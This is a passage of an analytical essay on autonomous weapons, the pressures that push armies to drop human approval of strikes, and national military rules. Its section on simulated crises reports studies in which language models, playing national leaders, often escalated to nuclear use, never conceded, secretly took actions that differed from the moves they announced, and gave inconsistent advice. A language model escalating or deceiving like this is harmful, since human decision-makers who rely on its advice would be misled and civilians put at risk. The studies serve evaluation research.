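| Finding | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drones or could call them off | They were following a preset route to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drones could analyse images on board | They used the images only to navigate |
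| Stored pictures of the terrain | They could find their way without satellite signals | People had also fixed the exact point to hit |
| Code listing kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software could select a propane tank | It did not do so on this flight |

The code is the most important of these findings. A missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, as *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish report on the investigation in Rzeczpospolita, also notes. If somebody had already programmed the exact point of impact, the drone would have had less need for software trained to find propane tanks, although the software might have corrected its aim. To establish what the software did on 6 July, investigators would need a record from that flight of which objects it detected and which one it selected. The point of impact is little help because the drone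 hit a wall.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters two largely intact drones, each containing an Nvidia computer, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. According to Meduza's summary, the readable computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas The Insider mentions computers found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Drones of the same model in the same series of attacks probably carried similar equipment, but their software could differ.

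Nvidia has since confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. This partly answers TechRadar's earlier point that no independent laboratory had publicly identified the chip. Photographs cannot verify the code, however, so the public still depends on experts from one side of the war for that. Russia has not confirmed any of it.

Bondar told the newspaper that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April report had mentioned civilian casualties from autonomous drones, but casualties can include the injured, and nobody had reported a death.

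People, not software, put these three victims in danger by sending explosives to a petrol station. A piloted drone could also have killed them, but an operator watching the video might have seen someone beside the building and turned the drone away. This drone had no antenna, so no one could do that. Its software could choose only among objects at one site, whereas the drones in the Ukrainian test could attack anything they recognised in their search area. The Ukrainian test is the larger departure from human approval, but the evidence for it is much poorer.

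More cases will probably be just as hard to settle. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video. Without such records, commanders will have trouble learning from mistaken strikes, and governments will find it easier to deny them. An onboard recorder could keep the evidence, but it would usually be destroyed with the drone or captured by the enemy.

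Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing similar weapons, which select targets independently, in Russian-annexed Crimea. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

### Ways to keep a person connected

If an operator can approve the target before jamming begins, the drone can complete the attack without a link. Better recognition software helps by letting her identify targets from farther away. CSIS reports that drones used to recognise targets at about 300 metres, but now average one kilometre in combat and can manage two in good conditions. If a jammer is effective within 500 metres of the target, the operator of a drone that can lock on only at 300 metres loses the picture too early. With a range of one kilometre, she can mark a lorry, approve the attack and let the software hold the course.

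An earlier approval leaves more time for things to change. At an assumed speed of 30 metres per second, a drone takes ten seconds to cover 300 metres, 33 seconds to cover one kilometre and 67 seconds to cover two. A bus could pull up beside the lorry during those 67 seconds, and nobody would be able to stop the attack. If a more powerful jammer cuts the link three kilometres out, the operator cannot see the target well enough to approve it, so she has to give up the attack or let software choose the target.

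Fibre-optic drones do not use radio. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and video and commands travel along the cable as light. Radio jamming has no effect on the drone, and the enemy cannot locate it by its transmissions. The operator keeps a clear picture even when the drone drops behind a hill, so she can wait until late in the flight to approve the target and can still change her mind. Both armies in Ukraine use such drones, which shows that jamming does not always force an operator to choose between losing the drone and letting it pick its own target.

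The cable has drawbacks. A spool weighing one and a half kilograms would take up half the payload of a drone that can lift three, leaving less for explosives or batteries. The length of the cable limits the drone's range, so the crew has to work fairly close to the front. A sharp turn or a tree can snap the fibre, and the drone then loses its link just as a jammed one does. Cable left on the ground may also lead the enemy to the launch site. For a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres, cable is impractical.

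Armies can also try to protect the radio link, for example by switching frequencies rapidly, using directional antennas, or flying a second drone that relays the signal from above. A relay shortens the distance each transmission has to travel and can carry the signal over a hill. But it needs an aircraft and often a crew of its own, and if the enemy shoots it down, every drone that depends on it loses contact.

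All these methods also keep a pilot occupied. A fibre-optic drone generally needs a skilled pilot for the whole flight, while CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and the officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed wanted to move as many of its soldiers as possible out of direct combat. An army in that position has a reason to automate its drones even where the link works.

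## Whether speed and rivalry push people out of the decision

An army short of soldiers may automate its drones for its own convenience, but rivalry can also push an army that would prefer to keep human approval to drop it, because its enemy may already have done so. If machines decide faster than people and the faster side wins, an army that waits for approval loses to one that does not. This argument implies that no army can keep requiring approval for long without risking defeat, whatever it has promised.

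The best-known version of this argument comes from the 2017 article "On Hyperwar" by John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company. They describe combat in terms of the OODA loop, a military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. The American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent" from that loop. Husain told C4ISRNET (2017) that AI would shorten the loop until it became "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places". Commanders would still set the goals, and machines could do much of the fighting.

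Someone who gives an AI an intent such as "stop the enemy crossing the river" is approving its actions in advance with almost no conditions, so even a hyperwar could fit the wording of the Clancy argument.

Husain was more cautious than the word "hyperwar" suggests. In the same interview, he said that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that people would choose whether to start a war. He also warned that too little human control, too soon, would compromise safety. In a later talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain expected that automation would eventually minimise human control over most decisions. Husain had a commercial interest in this forecast, which is based on reasoning about speed, not on any record of automated battles.

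### Where seconds matter

As the other steps in a strike get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so dropping it speeds up the strike by a larger proportion. Suppose an army needs 40 minutes to find a rocket launcher, bring a weapon within range and hit it, including two minutes for an officer's approval. Without that approval, the strike would be 5 per cent quicker, which would rarely change the outcome. If better software and faster missiles cut the other 38 minutes to two, the officer's two minutes would be half of the total, and removing them would double the army's speed.

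People have the least time to decide when the enemy controls the timing. A warship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a base under attack by a hundred small drones may have less than a second for each. Husain expected machines to start and control cyberattacks at a speed and scale that people could not match. Pilots on the ground would probably also struggle to keep up in close combat between uncrewed aircraft, because they see everything slightly late.

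Seconds matter much less when the attacker chooses the moment. A bridge will still be there tomorrow, and American planners spent months or years on the targets for the opening strikes against Iran. Seconds also matter much less during most of a siege, a blockade or an occupation. A mobile rocket launcher falls in between: if it will drive away in ten minutes, the army has time for a two-minute approval but not a twenty-minute one.

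The need for speed is therefore greatest in defence against missiles and drones, where the usual target has nobody on board. This limits how much the hyperwar argument proves, because a navy can let a gun fire automatically at missiles and still require an officer to approve every strike on land. But the argument remains strong for fast attacks on crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, and these attacks can kill people.

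### A game between two armies

The argument also depends on what the rival does. In a simple example, two armies each choose between keeping human approval for attacks and letting machines decide. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that army.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
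| A delegates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 by delegating. A does better by delegating whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 2 each, when both could have got 3 by keeping approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because A would gain by delegating even if it fully trusted B to keep approval.

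These payoffs leave out accidents. The machines may hit friendly troops, waste weapons on decoys, or kill civilians and turn allies away. Let k be the amount that such accidents subtract from the delegating army's payoff. A now gets 4 − k by delegating against an army that keeps approval, and 2 − k against one that delegates. If k is more than 1, A does better by keeping approval in both cases, because it gets 3 instead of less than 3 in the first and 1 instead of less than 1 in the second. Each army would then keep approval out of self-interest, without needing a treaty or any trust in the other.

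The result changes if falling behind is more dangerous. Suppose an army that keeps approval alone gets 0 instead of 1, and k is 1.5:

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2.5 |
| A delegates | A gets 2.5, B gets 0 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

Each army now does best by matching the other. If both expect restraint, both keep human approval and neither has a reason to change. If both expect delegation, both delegate, although they would be much better off if they could switch to human approval together.

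Which of these happens depends on what A believes about B. If A thinks B will keep approval with probability p, A expects a payoff of 3p from keeping it and (4 − k)p + (2 − k)(1 − p), or 2p + 2 − k, from delegating. For any k between 1 and 2, keeping approval is better when p is greater than 2 − k. With k at 1.5, A needs to think that B is more likely than not to keep approval. If safer weapons reduce k to 1.2, A needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, and once k falls to 1, no assurance is enough. Assurance is hard to provide because an army can add or remove an approval step by changing software, which also makes any agreement hard to verify.

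The term k includes only the harm that the delegating army itself suffers. In the first game, suppose delegation harms an army by 0.5 through its own accidents and harms its rival by 2, for example because the machines start unwanted fights. Each army still does better by delegating, whatever the other does, because A cannot avoid the harm from B's machines by keeping human approval for its own. If both delegate, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 3. Two rational armies could therefore both delegate even when each would have given up a good deal to stop the other.

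### What the evidence says about the payoffs

The game sets the gain from being the only side to delegate at one point, but the actual gain varies greatly between weapons. It is large for a ship under missile attack. It looks small so far for attack drones in Ukraine, because most of the improvement in hit rates comes from software that keeps the drone on course to a target an operator chose. In the US Air Force's experiment, AI tools drew up plans much faster than people did, but an officer could have used the time saved to check the plans, so faster planning doesn't by itself require anyone to give up the decision.

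It is harder to judge how much a country loses by keeping human approval when its rival does not. Ukraine's defence ministry has banned full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, while Russia has probably fielded a drone that picks its own targets. This is the closest thing to a real case of one side restraining itself, and public accounts of the Russian drone describe individual attacks rather than a change in the course of the war. But the case is weak evidence, because Russia's autonomous drones appear to be a small part of its force and Ukraine has reportedly tested similar weapons. A ship that waited for approval during a missile attack could sink, and the payoff for restraint would then be far worse than in the game.

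Accidents such as the Patriot shootings in Iraq show that k is above zero, but k measures only the army's own loss, which may be much smaller than the victims'. An autonomous drone that leaves no video may kill a family without its commander ever finding out, and if nobody investigates, the army loses almost nothing. Courts, journalists and allies raise k when they hold an army accountable for such deaths, and in the first game a large enough increase makes restraint the better choice.

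No war has pitted one mostly automated force against another, so estimates of what either side would gain if both delegated decisions to AI are largely guesswork. Armies will still act on their guesses. A general who believes the hyperwar argument may delegate early because he expects his rival to do so, and his rival may then follow for the same reason, even if both overestimate the advantage of speed.

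### If machines become better at identifying targets

Better software makes fewer mistakes, which lowers k and also weakens the humanitarian reason for human approval. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are rocket launchers and 100 are civilian vehicles. A reviewer rejects half of the civilian vehicles but also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the launchers. She spares 50 civilian vehicles and lets 45 launchers escape.

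With better software, only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are civilian vehicles. The same reviewer now spares five of them and lets about 50 launchers escape, so ten launchers escape for each civilian vehicle she saves, up from about one before. Those launchers may kill civilians too. If the software becomes accurate enough, requiring her approval could cause more civilian deaths than it prevents.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could eventually behave better in war than soldiers. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and under stress they may see what they expect to see. Robots don't have these emotions, and they can hold their fire until a target is confirmed because nobody dies if the enemy destroys them. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended attack against the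 law of war and block any that failed. He does not claim that existing weapons meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. Husain similarly told C4ISRNET that autonomous systems could be exposed to more danger than the law requires in order to spare civilians.

Much of this benefit is available without removing the human. The operator of a remote drone is not in danger from its target either, so she can also let the enemy shoot first. Arkin's comparison is most persuasive when the human is a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. A remote operator with good software and time to think is at a disadvantage mainly because she can still be angry, tired or prejudiced.

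Arkin's argument also conflicts with the argument from speed. A robot that waits until it is certain may lose to one that fires at 80 per cent confidence. Commanders under the pressure that Allen and Husain describe would be tempted to use the robot's advantages to fire sooner, and the protection Arkin hopes for would depend on their resisting.

Critics reply that recognising an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. Software that identifies objects very accurately may still miss that a lorry has stopped carrying troops, or that a soldier is trying to surrender. The law also protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, even if they give no sign of surrender. A human operator watching blurred video may also fail to recognise a surrender. These are serious objections to today's systems, but they concern performance, which could gradually improve with better software.

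The objection about responsibility applies however well the machines perform. A court can ask a soldier why he fired and punish him if he was reckless. If a well-tested machine kills a family by mistake, its commander may have had good reason to trust it and its programmers may have been careful, so nobody may be to blame. Arkin's defenders can point out that the law also excuses honest human mistakes, but a person who makes one can still be asked to explain it. People who accept the objection would keep human approval even if it led to some additional deaths, and whether they are right is a moral question that accuracy figures cannot settle.

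### Why war may resist automation

The case so far assumes that military AI will keep getting better at war. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist also at Georgia Tech, doubts this because of the nature of war. He wrote *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. He treats AI as automated prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information, such as what an image shows or what word comes next. As prediction gets easier, an organisation needs more good data and more judgement about which outcomes it wants in order to use it. A weather program can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

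Businesses can often supply both. A ride-hailing company has records of millions of journeys, standard maps and a settled aim, and stable institutions, such as technical standards and enforceable contracts, help keep these conditions in place. In war there are few comparable past cases, the enemy hides and lies, and people on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay finds that war meets almost none of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list as favouring machine learning. One of these is that the thing a system learns should not change quickly, so if AI does speed up war, it will undermine a condition it needs to work.

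His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Speed was the reason given for automating it, as it is for hyperwar. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published his objections in 1985. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that its designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and programmers had flown by helicopter to navy ships to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

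Lindsay expects AI to do best in military work that resembles civilian office work, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence work. Elsewhere, he thinks armies that rely on AI will need more people to maintain it, correct it and argue about what it should do. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) similarly concludes that dependence on AI will make human involvement in strategic judgements more important.

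Maven's history in Ukraine supports part of this, since engineers had to retrain its algorithms during the war. But the retraining worked, so a war can also produce the data a system lacks. Lindsay's view of what AI can do is dated too. One of his eight conditions is that a task should not require long chains of reasoning based on wide background knowledge, and the Air Force's planning experiment suggests that software can now handle some such tasks.

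He accepts that automation of some combat tasks is already happening. Phalanx fits his theory because its job stays narrow however chaotic the war around it is. His argument is therefore better evidence against a fully automated war than against a growing number of automated weapons. It also shows that automation may work badly, but not that armies will avoid it, because an army that overrates its software will underestimate k and may delegate anyway.

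Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. They answer for what their forces do, and Lindsay notes that they often press subordinates to explain and justify decisions. A staff officer who said only that the computer had recommended a strike would not satisfy them. Commanders also want to be able to stop an attack when a ceasefire begins or friendly troops enter the area.

A general's interest in keeping control only partly protects the limit. He may feel that a machine that follows his orders exactly gives him more control than two hundred operators who each use their own judgement. He could then remove the operators' approvals while increasing his own control over the campaign. He would have good reason to keep a recall button and limits on where the machines can go, but not necessarily to have anyone look at each target.

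### When automated forces meet

Fear of an unintended war is a stronger reason for restraint, because it affects governments as well as armies. Lindsay quotes a 1980s warning about "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD, in missile defence and nuclear response. Each side's system might work as designed and still produce a result that neither side wanted.

Suppose two rival fleets patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. Each boat returns fire within two seconds, and each side's software fires two shots for every one it receives. A faulty sensor causes one mistaken shot. The first reply is two shots, the second is four, and the tenth, within 20 seconds of the mistake, is 1,024. An officer who needs half a minute to understand what is happening will be too late to stop it. If each side instead fired one shot for every one it received, the exchange would continue without growing, and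 if they averaged fewer than one, it would die out.

The numbers are invented, and real boats would run out of ammunition, but the example shows that the danger comes from how the two sets of rules interact. Neither side can test that interaction in advance without knowing the other's software. Slow human approval or a preset limit, such as an order to stop after five shots and withdraw, can interrupt such an exchange, although each navy would worry that the other might exploit the limit.

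A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. If a machine will retaliate even if leaders hesitate, an enemy has less reason to hope that they will lose their nerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. Such threats are also more dangerous after a false alarm, because leaders' doubts would not stop the machine from retaliating.

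### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, also tested how AI behaves in a crisis. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

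At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. (King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

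GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, anyone who tested the model only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it, and real crises are likely to involve time pressure.

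The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to the side that had chosen the action. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an already extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

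These games are poor evidence of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The states were fictional, the models were playing to win, and in some scenarios they were told they might not get another chance. No humans played the games for comparison, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional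 force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

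Repetition may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each of the 32 decisions carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³²). A model that looks safe when it answers one question can therefore be dangerous over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between advising a government and trying to win a contest, and from each side's escalation provoking the other.

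Even the language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which one country could destroy a defenceless rival and win at once. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a separate test where the model's side was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

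Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, which makes the high launch rates unsurprising. The swings between languages are more informative, because the strategic position was the same in both. If similar swings occurred in real use, two allied staffs working in different languages could put the same crisis to the same model and get opposite advice.

None of these researchers proposes giving such models control of nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that the models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which draws on the King's College work, likewise predicts that the main effect will be on how people think about escalation.

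Inconsistency is itself a problem in an adviser. Jensen and colleagues' experiment ran each escalation prompt five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others did not. An officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and could not tell that asking again might have produced advice against it. She would still make the decision, but chance could have determined whether a nuclear threat was among the recommendations she saw.

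## What national military rules require of human decision-makers

Speed and rivalry may push armies to automate, but governments also set rules on who must decide. The Clancy argument lacks support as a forecast, and a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would provide it. The most detailed public rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers all the American armed services.

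### The American directive

The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This governs how engineers design a weapon and leaves open what an operator does in each attack, so it does not require a human in the loop. The directive does not define "appropriate", and "the use of force" could mean either sending out a drone for the night or hitting a particular lorry.

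The US rule allows autonomous weapons, since it sets out how officials can approve them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

These officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also look at test results, training, the risk to anything that isn't a target, and a legal review. These checks are sensible and resemble the limits that make advance approval safer. But the officials approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone knows what it will attack, and commanders can then use it many times.

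Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment
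- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar

The exemptions for operator-selected targets and non-lethal force closely match the two safeguards in the Clancy argument. The senior review therefore exists largely for lethal weapons that choose their own targets, which, by the argument's assumption, nobody has.

The directive also distinguishes a specific approval from an advance one. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular formation of tanks, but not if she selects only a model of tank. The rule would apply to some familiar examples as follows:

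| Weapon or system | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone steers itself to a lorry that an operator marked | No | The operator selected the target |
| Phalanx fires by itself at missiles attacking its ship | No | It defends a crewed ship, and the crew can stop it |
| A drone looks for a different lorry if jamming cuts its link | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| A drone attacks any rocket launcher on a road overnight | Yes | The commander selected only a type of target |
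| Maven proposes targets to an officer | Probably not | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The last row shows a large gap, because a rule about weapons probably doesn't apply to the work that Maven has taken over from people. The directive also excludes cyber operations and mines.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. Someone has to judge whether a software update, such as overnight retraining, makes a substantial difference, and an army at war would have an incentive to decide that it does not.

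In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense, a civilian, can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon if any of the reviewing officials asks. The weapon must still meet the design requirement about human judgement, and the service that buys it must still have lawyers review it. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require anyone to publish them.

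### What has changed since 2012

The phrase about human judgement was already in the original rule, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the department kept it in a May 2017 revision. So when Clancy's claim appeared in 2018, American policy did not guarantee that a person would approve each target.

The 2023 version changed little, mainly clarifying which weapons need senior review. One official described the update as "a clarification, not a major change", according to the US Department of Defense. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, compared it with the earlier version clause by clause and found the central wording unchanged.

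Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revised directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old text, and the Arms Control Association noted that it still did not explain the key phrase. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone operations abroad.

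One definition of "appropriate" may not suit both a missile defence system and a drone over a town, but the department could have written different rules for different weapons, as it did when it decided which ones need senior review.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, a person initiates the action in present systems, but the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

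The doctrine expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps out of it. The chapter is about the future of targeting, so it carries less weight than an order to field such systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Even so, the US military has now put in writing that it expects AI to go beyond pre-approved tasks.

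A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The statement describes current practice, and the department can decide which decisions are critical. It is also much stricter than the directive. According to *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, the administration announced in March that American policy did not prohibit the "development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons.

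A presidential memorandum in June then ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, describes a strategy with four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means AI systems should be reliable, steerable and controllable. Accountability, in this summary, concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. None of the pillars, as Edwards describes them, requires a person to approve a strike.

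That month the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported. The Pentagon can keep that promise by having a human approve each decision, even if agents have found the target, ranked it and chosen the weapon.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people could not agree on what "autonomous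 weapons" meant.

Around the start of October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two months later, its planners issued near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command will not by itself change who approves an attack, but a senior officer whose job is to get autonomous weapons into service will have good reason to press for quick approvals.

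### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

British policy is shorter and looser. In 2023 the government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, found projects on the Ministry of Defence's list that could contribute to such weapons.

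The government's assurance depends on the word "fully". POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that Britain operates the Phalanx defence system. Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British forces have used such defences for decades within set control parameters. These defences are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. So either the government means something narrower by "fully autonomous", or its assurance was wrong when given.

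The UK Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK called this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, because the wording rules out a weapon with no human involvement. But officials could decide that a commander's order at dusk is appropriate involvement for a road where jamming is heavy.

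In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." The defence ministry's public wording had never been that strict, so the officials may have been discussing an internal rule or an established practice. Other NATO countries were having a similar debate.

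The UK Ministry of Defence's plans for its Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, point towards more automation. The *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and asks them to design for operations at machine speed, with explainable software and audit trails that nobody can alter. The audit trails would be an improvement because investigators could find out what the software recommended and how long a person looked at it, but the trails would not guarantee that the person thought about the decision.

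The ministry's examples still include people. In one hypothetical case that POST describes, drones slip past a navy ship towards an island base, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that the ministry has given 26 companies contracts under a scheme for army targeting software, and that the scheme focuses on the "Decide" part of the cycle. Such software need not replace the human decider, but it could leave her with little more than the final confirmation.

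Andy Burnham's new government has increased Britain's investment in military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the country's defence plan provides more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August, Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

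British ministers have not announced that they are dropping human involvement. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records that when an MP asked in October about international regulation, the Foreign Office promised "safe, legal and ethical" military AI and did not mention human control. In November, Overton raised concerns in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) about human control under Britain's targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

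Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, gave the fullest recent statement in a parliamentary answer, probably after UN talks in November. He repeated the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" and added that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The stated policy therefore appears unchanged after the summer's reconsideration. This is only mildly reassuring, because the government could let machines choose targets in many situations without changing the policy's wording.

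### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

China has come closest of the four to endorsing a ban. In 2018, in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It described these weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once started and that learn and evolve by themselves. Most of the drones now worrying governments could fall outside that description if an engineer added a way to recall them or froze their software. China has fought no major war in decades, so there is little combat practice to compare with the policy.

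Russia has accepted in the same talks that people should control autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to choose the form of control, which commits it to almost nothing. Judging by wreckage found in Ukraine, it has probably fielded drones that select their own targets. According to the Russian magazine *Expert*, the state corporation Rostec announced in November 2025 that it was mass-producing attack-drone sights that use a neural network to identify targets. These sights may only assist an operator, so they are weaker evidence than the wreckage.

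Israel says its analysts independently verify every target, although officers who served during the war in Gaza have described much more cursory reviews. Its practice also differs by weapon. POST reports that Israel guards its borders with fixed guns that can aim and fire automatically at people or vehicles. Whether these guns need an operator's approval to fire depends on their settings and on orders, and the capability alone does not show that they have ever fired without it.

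Ukraine is the only one of the four reported to have an official ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. The ban evidently has some effect, since a Ukrainian drone maker has complained about it. But if the reported tests near Chasiv Yar and in Crimea took place, either the ministry permitted exceptions or units ignored the ban.

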